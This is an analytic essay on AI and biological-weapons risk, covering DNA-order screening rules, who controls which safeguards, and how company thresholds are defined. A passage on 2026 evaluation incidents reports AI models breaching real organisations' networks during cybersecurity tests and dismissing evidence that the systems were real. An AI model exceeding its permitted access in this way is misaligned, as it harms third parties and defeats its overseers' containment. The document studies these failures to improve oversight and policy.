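- Defence assumes that someone has used AI in a harmful way and makes the plan less likely to succeed.
- Remedy assumes that it has succeeded and limits the damage.

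Their worked examples concern elections, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the categories also fit biological weapons well. The categories correspond to terms in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, where risk depends on the number of attempts a year (a), the chance of success after a given time (p), how long attackers keep working (f) and the damage from each success (D).

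| Control | Type of adaptation | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Avoidance when it deters people; defence when it interrupts them | a, and f when an arrest ends an attempt early |
| Screening of DNA orders | Defence | p, with or without AI |
| Laboratory oversight | Defence | p, with or without AI |
| Disease surveillance | Remedy | D |
| Medical response | Remedy | D |

When the boundary is drawn around society, someone can work on each of a, f and D, which a developer had to treat as facts about the outside world.

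Suppose that screening DNA orders halves every chance of success in the earlier example with invented numbers:

| Situation | Risk before screening | Risk after screening | Uplift before | Uplift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 24 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| Protected model | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Screening halves the uplift from the protected model, from 6 to 3. It also halves the risk that exists without any AI, which no safeguard on a model can do, and it works even against someone with open or stolen weights. In this example, screening alone lowers the risk to 12 when the model is unprotected, and the developer's safeguards alone lower it by the same amount. Halving the number of attempts or the damage per success instead would give the same figures.

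The halving depends on screening working equally well against people with and without AI. If screening halved the chance of success without AI but cut the chance with the protected model by only a quarter, the risks would be 3 without AI and 9 with the model. The uplift would still be 6, so someone who looked only at uplift would miss the fall in total risk with the protected model from 12 to 9.

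This is a realistic concern. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a company that makes synthetic DNA, explains that most screening compares orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. He expects this to become less reliable as AI produces designs that resemble nothing in nature, so he wants both better screening technology and a legal duty to screen.

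### Who has to screen DNA orders?

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, and some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. A company that screens its orders checks the sequence and the customer, then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowledge on a computer and a biological capability.

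Much of the industry already screens voluntarily. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites a 2017 estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who share a screening protocol, had about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Its conclusion that the remaining 20% goes unscreened is too strong, because a company can screen without being a member and the estimate is nearly ten years old.

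Governments can leave screening voluntary, make it a condition of public money, or require it of every supplier. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these same options for the EU. In late 2026, each option has an example:

| Type of rule | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | UK guidance of 2024 | Suppliers that ignore it |
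| Condition of public funding | US policy of November 2026 | Privately funded buyers |
| Legal duty on suppliers | Bills in the US Congress and a proposed EU regulation, none of them yet law | Suppliers in other countries |

On 5 November 2026, the United States moved from voluntary guidance to a funding condition that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified tool hasn't authorised.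 An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

NTI considers this system workable but sees a large gap, because it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with customers both inside and outside the system may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on its funding. The policy won't be in full force until October 2027.

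*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, collects reactions from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories, but doesn't require it.

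Congress could cover private buyers as well. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill into one law early in the term that begins in January 2027. In the June letter, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the heads of the AI companies, biologists, security experts and former White House officials ask for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

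The British government has so far relied on advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* aims to limit deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate work. In February 2026, a minister confirmed to Parliament that the guidance was voluntary (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering a law requiring suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report warning signs.

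The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national rules on screening differ or don't exist. Screening is a small part of the proposal, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes mainly as a way to make European health biotechnology more competitive, with simpler regulation and easier access to finance. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first debate on the regulation in June 2026, so binding rules were still some way off.

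National rules also leave a gap between countries. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and argues that screening belongs in the AI talks between China and the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects economic pressure to partly close this gap. If foreign suppliers have to screen to sell to American customers, many may start screening without a treaty. That is plausible for suppliers that depend on the American market, but this pressure gives the others no reason to screen.

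### Laboratories, police and health services

The hazard statement also includes a place to work. A July report by the Congressional Research Service, summarised by Legis1 (2026), found that the United States had no single federal law enforcing biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with listed pathogens and toxins. Most other oversight comes from guidance, funding conditions and the industry's own rules.

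A US policy of 20 July 2026 tightened those funding conditions. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Institutions that take federal money must check all their life-sciences research against the new criteria, including work on unlisted agents. They must also monitor some research that they fund without federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who wants risks to be assessed and monitored across all biomedical research.

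These rules mostly apply to people who already work under supervision. They make it harder to misuse a university laboratory, which matters because an insider there could have the skills that most participants in the trial lacked. They do much less to prevent misuse of a private workplace that takes no public money.

The last part of the hazard statement, that nobody able to intervene knows, is largely a matter for the police, who rarely see the early signs themselves. An AI developer may see alarming questions and a DNA supplier may see an odd order, but either could have an innocent explanation. Under the new US policy, verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and Anthropic has reported accounts that it banned. These reports would be most useful if someone compared them, because a suspicious order is more concerning when it comes from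 a person whose AI account a developer has just closed. Records also help trace people after an attack, and the prospect of being traced may deter some from trying.

Disease surveillance and medical care make a successful attack less deadly. The Cabinet Office's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), includes a new national approach to biosurveillance, the monitoring of populations and the environment for signs of disease. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would put more resources into vaccines and preparing hospitals. Both can help even if no one knows whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, or whether AI played a part.

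Society takes time to adapt to AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures the effect. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. The US screening policy supports their concern. It came 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, while open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

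### Who pays for these defences?

Most of these controls cost AI developers very little. ChinaTalk counts this in favour of DNA screening, since the burden falls on suppliers rather than AI developers. Gammack describes that burden as higher operating costs, delayed orders and sometimes lost sales. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 also cites, expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Taxpayers fund much of the surveillance and hospital care. The heads of several AI companies have asked Congress to regulate a different industry, and critics can fairly object that AI companies earn money from models that add to the risk while other people pay for the defences.

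Suppose the highest acceptable uplift in the invented example is 10 units a year. Before screening, the unprotected model added 18, so the developer needed safeguards to meet the limit. After screening, the unprotected model adds 9, so the developer could switch its safeguards off and still comply. The total risk would then be 12, the same as with safeguards and no screening, so the screening that suppliers and taxpayers paid for would not have reduced it.

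Supporters of adaptation reply that part of the risk would exist without AI (3 of the 12 units in the example). They add that surveillance and vaccines also protect people against natural outbreaks, so the public has reason to pay for them regardless of AI, and that one developer's spending on safeguards could not make another company's open weights safe. Many DNA suppliers also want mandatory rules, because those that screen now lose orders to those that don't.

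Where a defence operates also doesn't determine who has to pay for it. Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and private companies to fund adaptation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a British laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defences against biological threats. A government could go further and charge developers a levy. The objection is therefore a good argument for making AI companies help pay for screening and hospital preparation, but a poor argument for doing without them.

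Preventing developers from using up the benefit of screening is harder, because relaxing a safeguard can be the right decision. If screening makes a dangerous answer much less likely to lead to a weapon, a developer could let its model answer more virology questions, which would help vaccine researchers. The public can take the benefit as a lower L-1, a lower L-2 or some of each. A fixed limit on uplift leaves that choice to the developer, even though others have paid for the screening.

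## Which party controls which state?

No single party controls every state that the four hazard statements depend on. A developer can retrain its model but can't refuse an order for DNA, and the DNA supplier that can refuse the order never sees the conversation that led to it.

The table below shows the strongest power each of six parties has over each of eleven states. A party "sets" a state if it can change the state by its own decision, which is control in the strict sense. It "influences" a state if it can make the state more or less likely while someone else decides, and "observes" a state if it can only learn about it.

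In a cell with an arrow, the entry before the arrow is for a hosted model, which stays on computers that the developer or its contractor runs, and the entry after it is for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. After the arrow, the operator and host columns describe copies that the operator and host run themselves, and the other columns describe a copy that a user runs at home. A government could influence almost any state by passing a law, so the government column covers only the kinds of things governments already do.

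| State | Developer | Operator | Host | User | Supplier | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge in the weights | sets → none | none → sets | none → sets | none → sets | none | observes |
| Copies of the weights | sets → influences | none → influences | influences | none → influences | none | none |
| Refusal behaviour | sets → none | influences → sets | none → sets | influences → sets | none | observes → none |
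| Classifier settings | sets → none | influences → sets | none → sets | observes → sets | none | observes → none |
| Account status | sets → none | sets | sets | influences → sets | none | observes → none |
| End-user identity (how well anyone has verified it) | influences → none | sets | none → sets | influences → sets | none | influences → none |
| Tools and instructions | influences → none | sets | none → sets | influences → sets | none | none |
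| Stored conversations | sets → none | sets | influences → sets | influences → sets | none | observes → none |
| Access to materials | none | influences | none | influences | sets | influences |
| Detection and response | influences → none | influences | influences | none | influences | sets |
| The user's intention | influences → none | influences | none | sets | influences | influences |

These entries are judgements about a typical arrangement, and a contract could change some of them. When the model is hosted, an operator can influence classifier settings by applying for verified access, but it can influence access to materials only if its product can place orders. Governments use their testing bodies to observe what a hosted model knows and refuses. OpenAI (2026) describes how one of these bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models with their cybersecurity classifiers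 switched off to measure their underlying ability.

Half of the 66 cells change when the weights are open. The developer loses power in ten of its eleven rows. It can't retrain a copy on someone else's computer, restore that copy's refusals or put a classifier around it. It has no accounts to suspend or conversations to store. It can use a licence to ask people to verify users or limit tools, but it can't see whether anyone complies. It has nothing to report to the police, so it no longer helps with detection, and users no longer risk a ban. It keeps some influence over copies because it can stop distributing its own.

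When a developer releases a model's weights, users gain most of the control the developer loses. Anyone with a copy can train it further, remove its refusals, leave out the classifiers, attach tools and delete the records, without an account or proof of identity. They can also share copies but can't get them back, so no one controls the number of copies after release, though every holder influences it.

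The operator's entries change in four rows. It gains the same powers over knowledge, refusals and classifiers in its own copy, and the same influence over copies. Its entries for accounts, identity checks, tools and records stay the same because it already set those in its own product. The host gains in six rows, because a company serving a hosted model follows the developer's configuration, while one running its own copy makes those decisions itself.

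Governments are worse off in five rows of the table. A testing body can still download the weights and test what knowledge they contain, even after further training, but it can't see how a private copy refuses requests or whether a classifier monitors it. No company reports bans or alarming conversations to the authorities, and official identity documents don't help if nobody asks for them.

The supplier's entries, the row for materials, and the user's intention all stay the same. Only the user, whom every other party is trying to stop, sets that intention.

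### From a hazard in society to a requirement on the weights

A hazard in a wider system becomes a requirement on a narrower one when someone turns it into a safety constraint and divides the work of meeting that constraint among the parties. Each party should get a share that it can carry out using the states it controls.

When control is divided this way, a requirement that is sound at the top can be out of date by the time it reaches the people who have to meet it. Leveson gives an example from an American military operation over northern Iraq in the early 1990s, where the hazard was firing on friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued guidelines on when pilots could fire, commanders adapted them to the operation, and a task force was responsible for a detailed local plan. In September 1991, the commander for Europe reorganised the forces and ordered a plan to match. Investigators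 found no evidence that anyone had finished updating the plan by April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters and killed 26 people.

Each share also depends on an assumption about what happens outside it. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked correctly, but the company had assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen, which was reasonable on a road.

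For biological weapons, the chain starts with the society hazard. Inverted, it gives this constraint:

> Nobody who intends mass harm may have usable instructions, materials and a place to work at the same time without someone able to intervene knowing. [L-1]

Suppliers can take responsibility for the materials, laboratories for the place to work, and police for acting on warnings. AI applications share responsibility for the instructions, and the table below traces their share down to the model weights.

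| Boundary | Requirement | Assumption about the environment | Who could check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | It must not let an unverified user assemble a usable plan | Suppliers and police stop people who get instructions elsewhere | Government, by placing test orders and following up reports |
| Application | The same | Verified users work under supervision | The institution that employs them |
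| Safeguarded model | It must not give actionable assistance to an account not cleared to receive it | Only people whom the operator has verified use a cleared account | The operator, from login records; the developer, by auditing the operator |
| Safeguarded model | The same | The operator's documents and tools don't supply what the model withholds | The operator, by testing the whole product |
| Weights kept by the developer | If they yield actionable assistance, they must stay where the developer can refuse to run them | Nobody has copied them | The developer and the host, with outside security auditors |
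| Weights for open release | They must not yield actionable assistance, even after modest further training | Attackers can't afford more training than the developer tested | The developer before release; independent or government testers afterwards |

The requirement applies to the developer rather than the operator because the operator of a hosted product doesn't set the model's refusals or classifiers. Those safeguards work only where the developer runs the model, so the requirement then has to apply to the weights. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the requirement has to apply to the knowledge in them, because neither the developer's safeguards nor its security can help after publication.

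No one can test that last requirement until "modest" has a number. *Deep Ignorance* offers one possible form by reporting how much fine-tuning its filtered models underwent. A developer could commit to a similar figure and state how long it expects attackers to stay below it. Once the weights are public, later tests would mainly serve to warn suppliers, police and health services that more of the burden now falls on them.

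Similarly, further up the chain, if someone steals a hosted model's weights, the parties who must stop the thief may not know about the theft. Whoever checks an assumption therefore also needs someone to notify when it fails.

L-2 adds the requirement that cleared biologists can get the help they need. A developer could meet both requirements by releasing filtered weights and serving an unfiltered version to cleared accounts, if the assumptions about cleared accounts and copied weights hold.

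Leveson and Thomas also explain when engineers can safely analyse parts separately and combine the results. One condition is that the parts behave the same alone as they do together, without feedback between them. The biological case does not meet this condition because an attacker who fails in the laboratory can go back to the application with a better question, so it is not enough to check each assumption once before launch.

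### When two parties share control

With a hosted model, the developer, operator and host can each suspend an account at their own level. This can help because one may catch what another misses. But Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas were a small part of all activity.

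Her example of two controllers giving conflicting advice is a mid-air collision in 2002. On the night of 1 July, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were flying at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The collision-avoidance system TCAS worked in both aircraft. The Boeing's crew received a TCAS instruction to descend and the Tupolev's crew received one to climb, but the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, a summary of the accident, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew did not. Both aircraft descended and collided less than a minute after the first TCAS warning. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, records 71 deaths.

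Leveson points out that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The designers of TCAS had already listed interference with air traffic control as a hazard, but the crews lacked an unambiguous rule about which instruction took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic service for its training and safety management.

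When an operator clears a virologist but the developer's classifier blocks her, the classifier's block always takes precedence, which results in L-2. It is less clear what should happen if a developer wants to ban an account immediately and the police would prefer to keep it open and watch it. The developer and the police would need to agree on a rule before such a case arises.

Control can also fail because each party leaves a job to the other. Leveson describes a satellite launch that failed because of wrong data on a software tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, since every group involved in testing assumed that another group had.

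In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents with a similar gap, in which one company relied on a control that another was supposed to provide. The incidents involved actions that models took themselves, not advice they gave to a person, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a model would help someone build a weapon.

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests without its usual safeguards to find out what the model itself can do, and that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but neither company knew that they did, because of what Anthropic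 calls a misunderstanding with its partner. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had switched off classifiers it controlled because it believed Irregular's environment was isolated. Meta described a breach of the same kind a week later. In a statement published in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular that inadvertently gave a Meta model internet access. OpenAI also disclosed an incident from Irregular's tests.

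These breaches went unnoticed for months. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed a different one, the attack on Hugging Face. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added another incident from January 2026. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, such breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This helps explain why people reading samples of the records didn't find them.

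AISI had a different problem in its own tests in July. It deliberately gave the models internet access and intended them to attack only a simulated network, but according to OpenAI, it hadn't told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. Models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the simulated network. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. A party that monitors the state it depends on can find out quickly that an assumption has failed.

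The companies describe responsibility differently. Meta names Irregular, while Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario, so the two may be counting different things. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts complained that Irregular's account leaves key questions unanswered, including how many incidents there were. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which may settle some of these questions.

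The missing isolation only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to act recklessly to finish the task. In repeated runs, one model, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The model's training, which is Anthropic's responsibility, therefore also failed as a safeguard. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

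Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every test, monitor the model as it works, and give it explicit limits. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on isolation and stopping rules with outside testers, and Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose, which would put one authority above both the developers and the testers. Leveson found that such an authority existed in both the launch failure and the helicopter shootdown but was too far from the work.

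Verified access to biological models creates a similar dependence. A developer that relaxes its classifiers for a research institution gives up one of its own controls and relies on the institution to check who is using the account. The institution may miss a stolen login, just as neither company noticed the open internet connection in the cybersecurity tests. The developer could test the institution's login checks before relaxing the classifiers, and keep monitoring the accounts after it stops blocking their requests.

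## Where do laws, company frameworks and published analyses draw the boundary?

Laws and company policies on AI draw a system boundary when they specify which things and people they cover, though they rarely use the word "hazard" as Leveson does. For biological weapons, most draw the boundary around the model or its developer, even when they describe deaths that depend on much outside that boundary.

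### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, as Rismani and colleagues point out. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market is the model's provider. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

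A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is called an operator in the biological case, but under the Act it is usually the provider of an AI system. The Act's "deployer" is a person or organization that uses the system for work, such as a hospital. Someone who uses the chatbot privately is neither a provider nor a deployer, so a would-be attacker who does this falls under criminal law instead of the Act.

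This division resembles the line between the safeguarded model and the application, but the duties are uneven. Most of the Act's requirements for systems apply only to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and web search and memory alone don't put a general chatbot in that category. If a user assembles a plan from the model's answers and the operator's documents, the party with the strictest duties controls only the answers.

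Model providers can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or show compliance another way. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must assess whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Some of those barriers are in laboratories and at DNA suppliers, so a provider has to estimate conditions in society even though it can act only on its own model.

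California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one route to such harm.

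The California definition covers risks from storing a model as well as from deploying it, so a developer that guards its weights badly is within the boundary. But the definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, which is a rough legal version of uplift. It also excludes L-2, because a cancelled vaccine project is neither an injury nor damage to property. The law places no duties on operators or DNA suppliers.

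The US standards agency NIST circulated drafts of voluntary guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and January 2025. The guidance is mainly for developers, though the second draft pays more attention to other companies in the supply chain. NIST asks developers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do. To make this comparison, developers again have to look outside their own boundary, though they remain responsible for what is inside it.

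### What the companies' thresholds describe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a policy that links what a model can do to what the company must do about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels. The entries below use the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

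| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and using, a known type of weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (since May 2026) | People who lack world-leading specialists | Developing a new weapon from start to finish |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat |
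| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself through tools | Creating a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | People with few resources | Causing mass casualties |

Each definition combines a property of the model with a kind of person and a real-world result. OpenAI's definition of its critical level also mentions tools, which belong to the application. A developer can't measure all of these elements by testing a model.

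The CB-1 threshold covers more than the evidence cited for crossing it. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the definitions that Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. That includes materials and execution, which are only inside the society boundary. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, but the evidence in the summary is about the model's answers, which give specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices did the laboratory work themselves, AI had no clear effect on whether they completed the central tasks, although the models were older.

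Without a laboratory trial, "crossed CB-1" means that the model's answers look good enough to help, on the assumption that the person can do the rest, not that anyone has observed the whole path. Anthropic had good reason not to wait for a trial of every model, because each would take months and a cautious developer should act before it has proof.

None of the definitions in the table includes L-2. A policy can still account for L-2 outside its definitions. For example, Anthropic writes in the introduction to its policy that it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large.

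### How a change of wording moved CB-2

Anthropic has changed CB-2 since it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the threshold under version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic (2026) lists this as a revision that better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Two days later, the company called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that reports its tests of the model.

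The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that the change weakens the policy. He seems right that it is harder to reach, because a model that could replace a world-leading virologist would surely help a moderately resourced team, but a model that only made such a team faster might not be able to replace anyone.

It is less certain that the new threshold is worse. If a shortage of top specialists is what stops these teams, the new threshold addresses the right obstacle and can be tested more directly than "significant help". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic presumes both that this shortage is the only obstacle that counts and that a new pathogen requires such a specialist. The new threshold would not cover a team that already had a good virologist but needed help with many smaller problems.

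The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, shows that the wording of the threshold can matter. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the old description of CB-2. This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because the sentence doesn't specify whether the help would be with new weapons. Still, a reader who saw only "below CB-2" would get a more reassuring picture than Anthropic gives.

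The word "unsafeguarded" also moves the boundary. Anthropic assesses the threshold for the model without its protections, then serves the same model to the public with classifiers, as Fable 5. Statements about what the model could do and what customers can get from it can therefore differ and both be true, so anyone comparing system cards has to check which of the two a sentence describes.

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, asked for better evidence on CB-2. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of came with the Opus 4.8 card in May, several models earlier. The group encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, expand the tests that people run by hand, and commission independent risk assessments. This is pressing because, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, another summary of the Mythos Preview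 card, that model had reached the top of many concrete tests, which left Anthropic to rely more on judgement.

Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. An attacker would have no reason to leave those techniques out. Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

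Anthropic also narrowed the worst case for security in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. ASL-3 is the set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic adopted for models that might help with such weapons. The standard had previously excluded only insiders whom a state had compromised in a highly sophisticated way. Leveson's worst-case environment still includes an employee who copies the weights, so Anthropic's requirement doesn't cover the whole hazard at the weights boundary, though a company may sensibly decline to promise a defence it can't yet provide.

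### Is a threshold a hazard, a cause or a trigger?

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a dangerous capability is a hazard under that definition. Under Leveson's definition, a hazard is a state that the developer wants to keep the system out of. Crossing CB-1 doesn't qualify, because Anthropic deliberately builds and sells models that it treats as having crossed it, including Mythos 5.1 and, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 5. Crossing CB-2 might qualify if a developer decided that it would never want a model with that ability, even on its own computers.

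Capability is closer to a cause, because the served model can't give actionable assistance without it. It contributes to the hazard much as a full tank contributes to a toxic release, but it causes no harm while the safeguards hold.

The companies mostly use thresholds as triggers for action. Anthropic describes the original policy of 2023 as a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. This suggests a hazard that does meet Leveson's criteria:

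> The developer serves a model that has crossed a threshold without the safeguards that the threshold calls for. [L-1]

A developer controls both parts of this state because it decides when to serve a model and which safeguards to run. For a year, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations, and no model had to gain a new ability for this to happen. That year is arguably an example of this state, depending on whether the company's rules required the classifiers for that group.

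The trigger can also lead to L-2. Anthropic had no precise classifier when it decided that Fable 5 needed protection, so it blocked almost all biology. A threshold therefore works best if the developer has safeguards ready before a model reaches it, and poorly if the developer starts building them only after the model crosses it.

Feakins and colleagues compare capability thresholds to safety integrity levels, which engineers use for safety equipment such as an emergency shutdown. Engineers first assess the risk, then set the level that determines how much the equipment must reduce it. The comparison fits Anthropic's ASL-3 better than CB-1, because ASL-3 describes the protection while CB-1 describes the danger that makes it necessary. They also note that integrity levels tend to be based on industry standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars. AI developers set their own levels under voluntary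 commitments, so a developer can revise a threshold two days before publishing its next assessment.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made single thresholds less important. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations* reports that the company now emphasizes overall risk more, and that its regular Risk Reports cover all its models, while each system card covers one. This usefully widens the boundary, because when one model refuses a question, an attacker can try it on another model from the same company, and a system card for a single model would not reveal that.

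### What published analyses count as the system

Clymer and colleagues set out to show that, with safeguards, an AI assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level". The system consists of the safeguarded model and the developer's procedures for finding and fixing weaknesses. Because the claim is about an amount of risk, it doesn't specify a state that the system must avoid. In their scheme, safeguards succeed if they make a highly capable model about as risky as a less capable one without safeguards.

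The top claim covers the whole assistant, but the evidence for it covers much less. To connect the two, Clymer and colleagues add a separate claim that the assistant cannot pose risks of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one particular path. They leave that claim for a developer to support. It would be false if the assistant could pose such risks by helping an expert or a well-funded group, or by helping someone along a second path to the same weapon, and none of the tests they describe would detect this.

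Their definitions narrow the case further. A "misuse attempt" must take a novice more than two weeks, so someone who needs a few answers and finishes in ten days isn't counted. They also leave out open-weight models, including the argument that such models could offset their danger by helping society defend itself. These limits are reasonable for a worked example, but a developer that borrowed the top claim without them would promise far more than the argument supports.

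Another claim in the safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place for the whole deployment. The gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic would have appeared under this claim.

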